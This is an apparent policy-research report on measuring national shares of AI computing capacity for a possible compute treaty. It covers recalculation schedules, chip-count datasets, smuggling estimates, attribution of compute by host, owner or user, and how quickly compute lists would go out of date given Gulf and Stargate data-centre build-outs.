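| **What it measures** | National income, adjusted for debt and low income | GDP, openness, variability and reserves | 13 indicators of a bank's importance | Consumption of CFCs and halons per person |
| **How often** | Every three years | Calculated shares regularly; actual quotas at reviews up to five years apart | Every year | Yearly reports |
| **Age of the newest data when the result applies** | Two years, rising to five | About two years for calculated shares; actual shares still rest on data to 2008 | Two years for an increase, under one for a decrease | About a year, if states reported on time |
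| **Caps and floors** | 22% maximum, 0.01% for the least developed, 0.001% minimum | No cap, but compression helps small members | Cap of 500 on one category | None |
| **Who can block the result** | More than a third of states voting | Members with over 15% of votes, which the United States has alone; any member for its own quota | The FSB and national authorities | Nobody, once the parties had accepted a state as developing |

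UN rates follow the data much better than IMF quotas do, although both institutions require a vote. The difference depends partly on the required majority and partly on what happens if the vote fails. A UN scale covers only three years. If the Assembly adopted nothing, the organisation would have no agreed basis for its next bills, so even governments that dislike their new rates have a reason to settle. IMF quotas stay in force until members change them, so a member that would lose from realignment can wait. Such a member has a further reason to resist because losing quota share also means losing influence at the IMF, whereas a UN rate brings no extra votes.

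Suppose a compute treaty sets its threshold at 3% of world compute. State A signs at the end of 2026, and by the end of 2029 it is running a data centre that raises its share from 0.2% to 3.6%. On the bank timetable, A would appear in the upper tier in November 2030 and take on the heavier duties on 1 January 2032. On the UN timetable, the scale for 2031–33 would use data up to 2028 and miss the data centre. A would cross the threshold in the next scale, in 2034, if it kept its share while world compute continued to quadruple every three years. Under the IMF's rules, A's calculated share would probably pass 3% in the early 2030s, but its duties would change only if A and members with 85% of the votes agreed.

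Some of that delay has a purpose, because banks need time to raise capital and parliaments need time to find money for larger contributions. States need much less time to prepare for inspectors, so a treaty could apply new inspection duties within months of each recalculation and leave payments on a slower schedule. If governments insisted on voting on the payments, they could let each scale expire, as the UN does, so that no state could keep an old rate by refusing to agree to a new one.

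## Can each state's compute be measured every year, and whose is it?

The UN can calculate budget shares because national statistics offices measure income, and the Basel Committee can score banks because regulators make them report their exposures. AI chips have no comparable official count. Chip Briefing's *Weekly* quotes the New York Times as saying that the industry's lack of transparency makes computing capacity hard to measure. The newspaper relied on private estimates, including some from Epoch AI, a research group that publishes datasets on AI chips.

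In all of those datasets, the United States has roughly three quarters of the world's compute and China is a distant second. They are much less reliable for a medium-sized state near a 3% threshold. They also differ in whether they assign a data centre to the country where it stands or the country where its owner is based.

### From chip counts to a compute share

The calculation itself is simple:

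state's compute = sum over all chip types of (chips installed − chips retired) × (chip's speed ÷ H100's speed)

compute share = state's compute ÷ world compute at the same date

Estimates of Huawei's compute output depend heavily on how many chips it made. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates that the company produced about 200,000 Ascend 910B chips and 600,000 Ascend 910C chips in 2025. At 8-bit precision, an H100 performs about 1,980 trillion operations a second. A 910B is roughly 0.34 times as fast and a 910C about 0.78 times as fast, so Huawei's estimated output is 200,000 × 0.34 + 600,000 × 0.78, or about 536,000 H100-equivalents. The paper's simulation gives 530,000, with a 90% range from 450,000 to 620,000.

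Other analysts' estimates differed. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, projected 152,000 910Bs and 653,000 910Cs, or about 560,000 H100-equivalents using the same chip speeds. The investment firm Bernstein expected 350,000 of each, or about 390,000 H100-equivalents. The US Commerce Department estimated 200,000 Ascend chips in total, which would be at most 156,000 H100-equivalents, although it may have meant only chips made entirely within China.

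The precision at which chip speed is measured usually matters less than the number of chips counted. Epoch AI compares chips at 8-bit precision and the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues at 16-bit, but most chips run about twice as fast when the numbers are half as long, so the ratios stay similar. Neither measure includes memory or how quickly chips exchange data. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while world 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A treaty would have to specify one measure, and states with different kinds of chips would prefer different ones.

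Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips because, according to its *AI Chip Sales*, the stock is growing so fast that old chips make up only a small part of it. That is reasonable for a world total but could be unfair to a state that has stopped buying chips, because its worn-out chips would still count towards its duties.

### Four ways to count the same chips

The sales dataset provides the world total. It covers chips designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, which together account for most of the world's AI computing capacity. To count Nvidia and AMD chips, the researchers divide revenue by estimated prices. For Google's TPU chips, they work back from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them, and for Amazon's chips they start from the size of known data centres. The high estimate is usually about twice the low one.

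Nvidia's chief executive disclosed that by October 2025 the company had shipped four million chips of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and three million of the newer Blackwell generation, excluding China. This allows a partial check of Epoch AI's model, which estimates 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The estimates are fairly close, but Nvidia is also the company with the best public information.

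A change of method can change the total substantially. In January 2026 the researchers revised their assumptions about which generations of TPU Google had bought and what Broadcom earned on them. This raised their estimate of the number of TPUs by 5%, but their estimate of computing power by 36%. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) later put Google's TPUs at almost four million H100-equivalents, so a 36% increase adds about a million, or 5% of a world total of 20 million. Most TPUs are probably in the United States, so even if no chips were installed or removed anywhere, another state's share could fall from 3.1% to 2.95%, below a 3% threshold.

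Errors in Nvidia's figures distort countries' shares less, because nearly every country uses Nvidia chips. If Nvidia's total is 10% too low, most countries' counts are too low by a similar proportion and their shares hardly change. Errors in Huawei's figures almost entirely affect China's count, and errors in TPU figures mostly affect the United States' count.

Each state's count and the world total also have to be for the same date. About 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that only 16 million were running, assuming chips take a quarter to come online. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a total of 17.1 million. If a treaty body divided the chips running in each state by all the chips sold, it would understate every state's share by about a fifth.

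To assign chips to countries, Epoch AI uses three other datasets:

- **Owners.** Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides the total among companies, using their disclosures and analysts' estimates. It doesn't cover location, so an American company's data centre in Malaysia counts as American-owned. It groups Chinese buyers together but puts a significant minority of the world's chips under "Other", where the shares of most medium-sized states disappear.
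- **Imports.** This dataset combines customs records with estimates of domestic production. It takes advantage of the fact that Taiwan packages nearly all advanced AI chips, so most of them start their journey in one place. Customs records show where a shipment was declared to be going, which may not be where the chips ended up.
- **Known clusters.** *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) compiled public information on more than 500 large groups of AI chips. The dataset gives the location of each, but it covers only about 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity.

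| Dataset | Period | What decides the country | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known clusters | May 2025 | Location | About 75% | 15% |
| Owners | End of 2025 | Where the owner is based | 71% for five companies alone | Just over 5% |
| Imports | Since 2022 | Where chips were shipped or made | 72% | About 10% |

The five companies whose combined share Epoch AI calculates are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. The total American share by ownership is higher because it also includes companies such as SpaceX, which owns xAI's chips.

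The import shares in the table come from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. A Taiwanese news article by 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, adds that the United States obtained 78% of the new compute in the first half of 2026. It also reports that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but 10% of their computing power, because it relies more on slower chips. The article wrongly describes Epoch AI as part of the University of Washington, but its figures for the whole period match Epoch AI's own.

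### Why China's share is 5%, 10% or 15%

The ownership figure leaves out smuggled chips, which could explain most of the gap between 5% and 10%. At the end of 2025, China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents that it had imported legally or made itself. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in another 660,000. That makes about 1.9 million in total, or 9% of the 20 million sold worldwide. The world total already includes the smuggled chips, because Nvidia recorded them as sales to other buyers.

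The result is close to the import figure, partly by chance. The import data cover several years of shipments and extend into 2026, while the ownership figure covers the stock on one date. Customs records also miss some smuggled chips. China's share at the end of 2025 would have been about 7% with Epoch AI's low estimate of smuggled chips and about 14% with its high estimate.

The 15% figure is older, and China's share by ownership has fallen over time. The cluster data are also incomplete in ways that are hard to correct. A note by the Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because they include only verified systems. But the dataset also misses many American clusters, so 15% is too high if the researchers found a larger fraction of China's clusters than of America's.

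None of these figures includes chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. The owners dataset counts these chips under the cloud company, while the other two count them under the country where they are located. China's share by use must therefore be higher than its share by ownership, but the datasets do not show how much higher.

China's tier would depend on which dataset the negotiators had chosen if the threshold were 10%, but not if it were 3%, because China is above 3% on every measure. The American figures are closer together, between 71% and 78%, and no plausible threshold falls within that range.

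### Smuggled chips and mislabelled servers

Epoch AI estimates, using two methods, that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China up to the end of 2025. One method starts with the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing, about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and subtracts false allegations and chips that never reached China. It then adjusts for undiscovered cases, using a central guess that about a quarter of diversions are discovered. That guess is based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. The resulting estimate is 530,000 H100-equivalents.

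The other method estimates sales inside China, where selling the restricted chips is legal and dealers advertise them fairly openly. The researchers multiplied the estimated number of dealers by the volume each one sells, and got 700,000. The two results support each other to some extent, but they rely on some of the same press reports.

Two cases account for nine tenths of the allegations. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, or about 141,000 H100-equivalents. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that appears to have about 50,000 fewer chips in its data centres than it imported. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China.

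More recent evidence suggests that the total is at least as large as the central estimate. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found further diversions in six months of government records and thinks its findings almost certainly understate the problem. SemiAnalysis now says that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026, *No Red Flags*). A data centre typically uses about 1,400 watts for each H100, roughly twice the power of the chip alone, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.1 million H100s. That number would be higher if the firm counted only the chips' own power, or if many of the chips are newer models. SemiAnalysis's total also covers most of another year, so it doesn't contradict the estimate for 2025.

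Smuggling also distorts the figures for the countries that chips pass through. Megaspeed's missing chips are equivalent to about 111,000 H100s, roughly 0.6% of the world total at the end of 2025. If they did go to China, a count based on import records would still put them in Malaysia, where the company's data centres are. An error of that size would hardly affect China's tier but could push Malaysia over a threshold.

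Trade records show the same problem. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz compares Chinese and Malaysian trade records for 2024 and 2025. China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. That figure is rough, because some of the servers may have been ordinary ones and exporters and importers often record the same trade differently. Still, the direction of the gap is consistent with smuggling, since smugglers have to deceive customs officers in Malaysia, which requires permits for American AI chips, but have less reason to hide the goods from Chinese officials.

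Malaysian customs has caught some of the false declarations. In June 2026 officers at Kuala Lumpur airport seized 72 servers worth S$16.7 million that the sender had described as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes a later shipment declared as "electric components". Both were bound for another Asian destination. If they had got through, they would have appeared in trade statistics under categories that nobody counting AI chips would check.

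Even honest declarations are hard to use because customs codes do not separate AI chips from other processors. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026) reports $304 billion of world imports under the processor code in 2023, but that code also covers the chips in phones and laptops. Hong Kong received 20.2% of these imports and the United States 4.9%. A treaty that applied its formula to these figures without adjustment would put Hong Kong well ahead of the United States. Epoch AI's researchers have to work out which shipments contain AI chips, and different assumptions would give different national shares.

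### How the UAE got 23 million H100-equivalents

*The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, a ranking by the American data centre company TRG Datacenters, shows how overlooking a column in these datasets can distort the results. It puts the United States first, with 39.7 million H100-equivalents, the United Arab Emirates second, with 23.1 million, and China seventh, with 400,000. The UAE's figure is larger than Stanford's total for the world.

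The ranking's other numbers suggest the cause. It lists about 188,000 chips in the UAE, so each would have to be as fast as 123 H100s to account for the country's listed compute. A GB300, one of the fastest chips in the underlying data, is about as fast as two and a half H100s.

The company used Epoch AI's cluster dataset, which includes clusters that nobody has built yet. The table published by Epoch AI has four large entries for the UAE, and it marks all of them as planned:

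| Planned cluster | Power, MW | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi campus, full size | 5,000 | 20 million |
| Stargate UAE, full size | 1,000 | 2.5 million |
| Stargate UAE, first stage | 200 | 250,000 |
| G42 and Microsoft cluster | 100 | 55,000 |
| Total | 6,300 | 22.8 million |

The totals nearly match the ranking's 23.1 million H100-equivalents and 6,400 megawatts, so announced clusters account for almost the whole figure. The sum also counts some capacity more than once, because the first stage of Stargate UAE is part of the full Stargate site, which is part of the 5,000-megawatt campus. The ranking has so few chips for so much computing power because the two largest entries give no number of chips. Epoch AI's notes describe the figure for the campus as a very rough estimate based on its planned power supply and a completion date of 2030.

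Saudi Arabia and South Korea, like the UAE, have inflated ranks. Four planned clusters make up nearly all of Saudi Arabia's 7.2 million H100-equivalents, and South Korea's 5.1 million matches a single planned site. China's figure is too low because its public data mostly omit large future projects and many existing systems. China ranked second in Epoch AI's own analysis of the clusters operating in May 2025.

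A treaty could prevent this mistake by defining when a chip counts as installed. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), published by a venture capital firm, offers one example by separating chips that are deployed, being installed or only announced. It also does not count a rented cluster a second time for its tenant.

### Whose compute is Stargate UAE?

Even a perfect count of chips would not settle which state to attribute them to. The obvious options are the state where the chips are located (the host basis), the state where their owner is based (the owner basis) and the state where the organisation using them is based (the user basis). For a Google data centre in Iowa that trains Google's own models, all three are the United States. But at Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, companies from two countries would divide the roles.

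G42, the Abu Dhabi company that the American export rules now favour, is building the site. When the partners announced the project in May 2025, they said that the American companies OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. OpenAI is also the intended user. It is less clear who will own the chips. Epoch AI's cluster table lists the owner as "Stargate (OpenAI)", but its owners dataset lists Oracle as the owner of the chips in the American Stargate sites, which Oracle rents to OpenAI. In Abu Dhabi, G42 could also be the owner, because the US government has approved it to buy large numbers of chips itself.

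The size of the first stage is uncertain too. The cluster table includes an assumption that the first stage's 200 megawatts will power 100,000 GB300s, or 250,000 H100-equivalents. But it also lists a calculated power requirement of 350 megawatts for that many chips. At that rate, 200 megawatts would power about 57,000 chips, or 143,000 H100-equivalents.

| Basis | State that gets the first stage | What a treaty body would need to know |
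|---|---|---|
| Host | UAE | Where the chips are |
| Owner | UAE if G42 owns the chips; the United States if Oracle or OpenAI does | Who bought the chips, and which company controls the buyer |
| User | United States, for the part that OpenAI uses | Who rents the chips, and how many |

If compute is counted by owner, the chips could change country without moving. If G42 owns them and becomes an American company to keep its licence exemption, they would count towards the United States' total instead of the UAE's. Chips owned by a joint venture would be even harder to assign to a country. Epoch AI notes that outside investors or a data centre developer may own part of the compute that it attributes to a technology company. A treaty would need a rule for allocating jointly owned chips, perhaps by each partner's stake or by who controls the venture.

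Under the user basis, the treaty must define who counts as a user. OpenAI decides what runs on the chips, but many of the people sending it questions may be in India or Germany. For most purposes the company is the better choice, because it decides whether to train a new model and can be required to test it. The body applying the treaty would also have to trace chains of contracts. According to the cluster table, the plan for the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, is that the site's developer leases the cluster to Oracle, Oracle leases it to Microsoft, and Microsoft rents it to OpenAI. If the body checked only the site's direct customer, it would record Oracle as the user instead of OpenAI.

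Leading AI companies own little of the compute they use, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Epoch AI estimates that those two and xAI together had fewer than four million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, less than a quarter of the compute then running. Most of the rest goes to other cloud customers, advertising systems, AI features in search and the large technology companies' own models. A count of installed chips shows what a state's companies could do with them, but gives little indication of how much is going into frontier training.

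### Choosing a basis for each duty

A treaty can use different bases for different duties. Inspection fits the host basis because only the UAE can let inspectors into a building in Abu Dhabi. Registering a site and protecting it from theft also fit the host basis. If these duties followed ownership and Oracle owned the chips, the United States would be obliged to allow inspections of a building that it could not open without the UAE's consent.

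Rules about training fit the user basis better. Suppose a treaty requires states to approve any training run above a certain size. OpenAI's engineers know what they are training, and American regulators can demand their records and penalise the company. The UAE could see how much electricity the site used, but would have trouble telling whether the site was training a model or answering customers. Rules about testing finished models also fit the user basis better, since the company can move a model to another country after training it.

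The owner basis suits reports of purchases, sales and disposals, because the owner has the invoices and serial numbers. It is also a reasonable basis for payments, because owners earn the rental income and their home governments can tax their profits. The UAE might reasonably object to paying a larger part of a treaty's budget for chips that earn money for an American company. Other states could answer that the UAE invited the data centre and would benefit from the investment. The drawback of the owner basis is that companies can rearrange ownership on paper, whereas moving a gigawatt data centre takes years.

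If different duties use different bases, each basis needs its own set of shares totalling 100% worldwide. Adding a state's host and owner shares would count many chips twice. The treaty would also need to specify what happens when one government's duty depends on another's help. For Stargate UAE, American regulators might need electricity records from Abu Dhabi to check what OpenAI had told them.

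A recent American export rule shows that a government can regulate computing power by who uses it, rather than by where it is or who owns it. Until November 2026, Chinese companies could generally rent restricted chips in foreign data centres because the chips never entered China. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026) that a rule in effect since 19 November requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. A Singaporean-owned data centre in Malaysia can therefore need a licence because of its customers.

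The rule also uses a list of host countries. According to WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*, the rule introduced licensing requirements for shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil after reports linked restricted chips in China to companies operating in Malaysia and Singapore. Naming the countries reduces the number of shipments that officials have to examine, but Chinese customers may look for data centres in countries that aren't listed.

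Calculating compute shares on the user basis would require more information than this rule does. American officials only have to decide whether Chinese use of a particular data centre is significant. A treaty body would need to know how much of each data centre every customer used over the year, and where each customer's parent company was based. Cloud companies have most of that information for billing, but they regard it as confidential, and their direct customer may be a reseller rather than the end user.

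### What official counts could add

The main obstacle to calculating compute shares every year is that Epoch AI's researchers have to infer facts that companies already know. Nvidia knows how many chips it sold and to whom, a data centre's operator knows how many are running, and a cloud company knows who rents them. Speed is less of an obstacle. Epoch AI updated its sales and import data in November 2026, so its figures are already more recent than the income data behind the UN scale.

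The 90-day registers in the longer treaty drafts would collect enough of this information to calculate each state's share on the host basis. To calculate shares on the other two bases, negotiators would have to add the owner and main customers to the registers. They would also need to set a date when each year's figures become final. Otherwise, a later change of method, like the one that raised the estimate for TPUs, could reopen every state's tier assignment.

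A treaty body could check reports from different companies against one another. If chip designers reported deliveries by serial number, it could compare them with the registers and look for chips that had left one list without appearing on another. Electricity records would provide a rougher check. If each H100 uses 1,400 watts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, a site drawing 140 megawatts could run about 100,000 of them. Newer chips would provide more H100-equivalents for the same power, so officials would still need to know which models were inside.

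Inspections can reveal errors in counts based on paper records. Megaspeed, for example, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but when Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. A count based on import records alone would have placed all 136,000 in the region. Treaty inspectors could find the same kind of discrepancy by visiting sites, but tracing the missing chips would take a separate investigation. Visits would be less useful against a government determined to hide a site.

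Chips could also be used to confirm their own location. One method measures how long signals take to travel between a chip and computers in known places, which limits how far away the chip can be. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) reports growing interest in such methods among American policymakers as a way to detect smuggling, and introduces a study of what they can and cannot do for export controls. In a compute treaty, they would help mainly with the host basis, because knowing that a chip is in Abu Dhabi does not establish whether G42 or Oracle owns it, or whether OpenAI is using it.

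If the threshold is a share, the United States needs as careful a count as the states near the threshold, even though nobody doubts which tier it would be in, because an error in the American count changes every other state's share. If the threshold is an absolute amount, the treaty body could accept a rough figure for the United States and send its inspectors to the states whose tier is in doubt.

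## How quickly would compute duties have gone out of date in the Gulf and at the Stargate sites?

A fixed list goes out of date when the states on it and the states off it build at different speeds. If a state's compute grows by a factor g each year and the world's by a factor G, then:

share after n years = first share × (g ÷ G)ⁿ

World compute has recently grown about 2.6-fold a year. At that rate, a state that installs nothing keeps 38% of its share after one year, 15% after two and 6% after three. A state that starts with 5% of world compute and stops buying chips falls below 1% in about 20 months, even though it still has all its chips. Even a state that doubles its compute every year loses almost a quarter of its share annually.

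The same arithmetic works with purchases. If the world's stock of compute grows 2.6-fold in a year, 62% of the stock at the end of that year is new. A state's share is then 38% of its old share plus 62% of its share of the new compute. A state with 1% of the stock that buys 5% of the new compute has about 3.5% a year later, so shares soon reflect recent purchases.

### How much compute the world had in 2026

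The 2.6-fold figure, from Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, describes growth in total capacity. Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold, according to Epoch AI. An older Epoch AI estimate, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, put growth in total capacity at 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but that average includes the 2023 surge.

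The two recent figures are consistent. Companies bought about 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025, which brought the total to 20 million. If they buy 2.5 times as many in 2026, they will add 33 million, and the total will grow about 2.65-fold.

The totals for earlier years are sums of Epoch AI's quarterly estimates. In this table, the 2024 figure extends the trend of that year's first three quarters, and the 2026 figure assumes 2.6-fold growth.

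| End of year | H100-equivalents sold | Growth during the year | Amount equal to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.28 million | – | 2,800 |
| 2023 | 1.6 million | 5.6-fold | 16,000 |
| 2024 | 6.7 million | 4.3-fold | 67,000 |
| 2025 | 20 million | 3.0-fold | 200,000 |
| 2026 | 52 million | 2.6-fold | 520,000 |

Epoch AI's early totals are too low because it counts Nvidia's chips only from 2022, Google's from 2023 and everyone else's from 2024. Even so, the amount of compute equal to 1% of the world total must have grown well over 50-fold in four years.

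Published chip totals for late 2025 range from 15 million to 21 million, mostly because some count chips delivered and others count chips sold or running. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gave roughly 15 million delivered, which is consistent with 20 million sold by the end of December if the earlier figure covers deliveries up to about September. Only about 16 million were running at the end of the year. The highest total was about a million H100-equivalents too high because the owners dataset counted some of Oracle's chips twice, an error the researchers corrected in April, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026).

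At a growth rate of 2.6-fold a year, about 32 million H100-equivalents would have been sold worldwide by mid-2026, and 26 million would have been running. At the older rate of 3.3-fold, 36 million would have been sold. Sales of Google's chips provide a rough check. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped two million H100-equivalents of these chips in the third quarter of 2026. At the lower growth rate, that would be nearly a quarter of all the compute sold that quarter, which is close to Google's usual share.

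The shares below count only running chips. They use a world total of 42 million for the end of 2026, which is 2.6 times the 16 million of a year earlier.

### What the Gulf has built

The UAE's plans are far larger than what it has built. The campus that American and Emirati partners announced in May 2025 would draw 5 gigawatts, which is a quarter of the country's current electricity demand according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). Its first phase is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster that costs $30 billion. Construction began in 2025, and the first 200 megawatts are due in 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

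The builders have roughly kept to that date. Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*, reported on 8 December that two buildings for the first 200 megawatts were complete, and that the developer was about to deliver a separate 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, north of Dubai. But a building adds no compute until its chips are running. If a treaty counted running chips on 31 December, installing them a few weeks late could keep the whole first stage out of the UAE's share for another year.

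The export licence that G42 received in November 2025 covered about 88,000 H100-equivalents, perhaps half of what the two buildings can hold. Since July 2026, G42 and the American partners have not needed licences, so American export rules are no longer the main limit on the site.

Saudi Arabia is at an earlier stage. Humain, the state-backed AI company, said in 2025 that it aimed to have 1.9 gigawatts of data centres by 2030 and to open the first two, of up to 100 megawatts each, in early 2026. It received the same approval as G42 but needs a licence for any chips beyond that. If Humain had installed every approved chip by the end of 2026, Saudi Arabia would have gained about 0.2% of the world's running compute.

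### War damage and a new plan

The war between Iran and the United States and Israel began in February 2026. In March, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video presenting Stargate UAE as a possible target. The site is near an air base that hosts American troops.

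The UAE has since been revising its plans. Four people familiar with the project told Reuters the 5-gigawatt campus would probably become a network of data centres around the country. Officials were also considering air defences, underground buildings and, for the most sensitive data, sites inside mountains. Two of Reuters' sources said the first phase would go ahead largely as planned, with some extra protection. G42 said work was progressing as planned. Reuters could not establish whether the changes would delay the later phases.

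Spreading the campus out would not change the UAE's compute share, because the chips would still be in the UAE. But inspectors would have many sites to visit instead of one, some of them underground, and a duty that sent inspectors in proportion to a state's share would not account for this. The treaty would also need a rule for damaged sites. If a data centre is out of service for nine months, its chips may be intact but not running, and a state near a threshold could leave the upper tier because of an attack and re-enter it after the repairs.

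The war's larger effect may be on the timetable. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, uses a financial model of data centres in different countries and finds that the speed of getting power matters more than its price. It ranks the UAE as the most attractive country to build in and the United States as the second, but the UAE drops to fourth if the war delays Emirati projects by 18 months.

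In the same model, a year's delay reduces the lifetime value of a 100-megawatt American data centre by more than $500 million, or just over 5%. But the same chips' share of world compute falls by 62%, because the rest of the world keeps building. After 18 months, it has fallen by three quarters.

### From megawatts to shares

Converting the UAE's gigawatts into H100-equivalents requires a comparable site whose power and chips are both known. The best documented is the first American Stargate site, in Abilene, Texas, where the developer disclosed 50,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips per building. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) estimates that the site's eight buildings will draw 1.2 gigawatts, including cooling, and run a million H100-equivalents, or about 830,000 per gigawatt. For sites due in late 2028, the researchers expect more efficient chips to raise this to about 2.1 million per gigawatt.

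| Total site power | With chips like Abilene's | With chips expected in late 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 megawatts | 170,000 | 420,000 |
| 1 gigawatt | 830,000 | 2.1 million |
| 5 gigawatts | 4.2 million | 10.5 million |

The main uncertainty is what developers include in their megawatt figures. Some count the whole site, while others count only the computing equipment. At another Texas site, in Shackelford County, Epoch AI raised the developer's figure of 1.4 gigawatts for computing equipment to about 2 gigawatts by adding cooling and other needs for the hot climate. If the 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi are for equipment alone, the first stage could run about 240,000 H100-equivalents, close to the 250,000 in Epoch AI's table of planned clusters.

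The first stage is therefore 0.4% to 0.6% of the compute running at the end of 2026, assuming its chips are on by then. Adding the Ajman data centre and the chips Microsoft had said it was licensed to bring into the country by late 2025, about 26,000 H100-equivalents, would raise the UAE's share to between 0.7% and 0.9%. Other cloud companies also have chips there, so the share could be above or below 1%. It is far below the 3% threshold that the imaginary state A crossed with a single gigawatt.

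The site would have been much larger by comparison two years earlier. According to Epoch AI, the largest AI data centre in August 2024 was Google's, with 80,000 H100-equivalents, and xAI's Colossus 1 reached 200,000 in February 2025. At the end of 2024, the site's 170,000 H100-equivalents would have been 2.5% of all the compute ever sold. The size of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months, so a site that would have been the world's largest when planning began may be ordinary when it opens.

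Yet the UAE's share of the world's AI compute has grown. Microsoft had accumulated chips equivalent to about 6,800 H100s there under licences from the Biden administration, or 0.1% of the world total at the end of 2024. If those chips were most of what the country had, its share has at least quadrupled in two years, while the world total grew almost eightfold.

### The American Stargate sites

OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank plan seven Stargate sites in the United States, with a combined capacity of more than 9 gigawatts. Epoch AI estimates that they could eventually run about 20 million H100-equivalents, as much compute as the world had at the end of 2025. In April 2026 only Abilene was operating. Four of its eight buildings were running, with about 500,000 H100-equivalents. That was 2.5% of the world's running compute, several times what the first stage in Abu Dhabi will add. Epoch AI has since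 listed Abilene as the third-largest known AI data centre, with 824 megawatts of computing equipment. The site's total power in April was only 600 megawatts, so more buildings must have opened.

The New Mexico site is the largest of the seven. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects 5.1 million H100-equivalents there by the end of 2028, at a cost of $66 billion. Epoch AI had projected 4.6 million in April. Satellite images from June 2026 show foundations, earthworks and the beginnings of the main buildings, but nothing in operation.

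The New Mexico site's 5.1 million H100-equivalents should be compared with the world total at the end of 2028. If growth continues at 2.6-fold a year, 281 million H100-equivalents will be running by then, and the site will have 1.8% of them. If world compute only doubles each year from the end of 2026, the site will have 3.1%. All seven sites together would have between 7% and 12%. Dividing the New Mexico figure by the 2025 world total of 20 million would overstate the site's share, putting it at a quarter.

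Plans for individual sites have already changed. OpenAI meant to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts, then decided to put that capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft took over an adjacent 900-megawatt site. Lordstown in Ohio has banned future data centres, and there is local opposition in Michigan. None of this would affect American duties under a tier system. If the whole project failed and nobody used the chips elsewhere, the American share at the end of 2028 would be two or three percentage points lower, but still above 70%.

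Stargate could have more effect on Japan, which hosts none of it. According to announcements from 2025, SoftBank, a Japanese company, will own the hardware at the sites in Ohio and in Milam County, Texas. If the treaty assigned chips to their owner's home country, those two sites could add 1% to 1.7% of world compute to Japan's share.

### Lists from 2022, 2024 and 2026

The table shows which states would probably have been listed if negotiators had drawn up lists at the end of 2022, 2024 and 2026. Chips are counted in the country where they are located, and the absolute threshold is 100,000 H100-equivalents.

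| Threshold | End of 2022 | End of 2024 | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | United States, China | United States; China close to the line | United States; China close to the line |
| 5% | United States, China | United States, China | United States, China |
| 1% | United States, China, perhaps Italy and a few others | United States, China, several smaller hosts | United States, China, probably Malaysia and several others; UAE close to the line |
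| 100,000 H100-equivalents | United States | United States, China, perhaps a few others | United States, China, Malaysia, the UAE once its chips run, and several others |

The evidence is good for the United States, fair for China and thin for other countries. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers 86 sites with an estimated 44% of global AI compute, so a country's total compute could be well above the sum for its known sites.

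**At a 10% threshold**, China is the doubtful case. After the United States restricted exports of its best chips in October 2022, Nvidia designed slower models for Chinese buyers. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates imply that those models made up 11% of the compute sold worldwide in 2023. Their successor and Huawei's chips together made up 7% in the first nine months of 2024. Smuggled chips raised China's share above both figures. At the end of 2025, China had about 9% of the world's compute, including smuggled chips, while the import data put its share of all compute sold since 2022 at about 10%.

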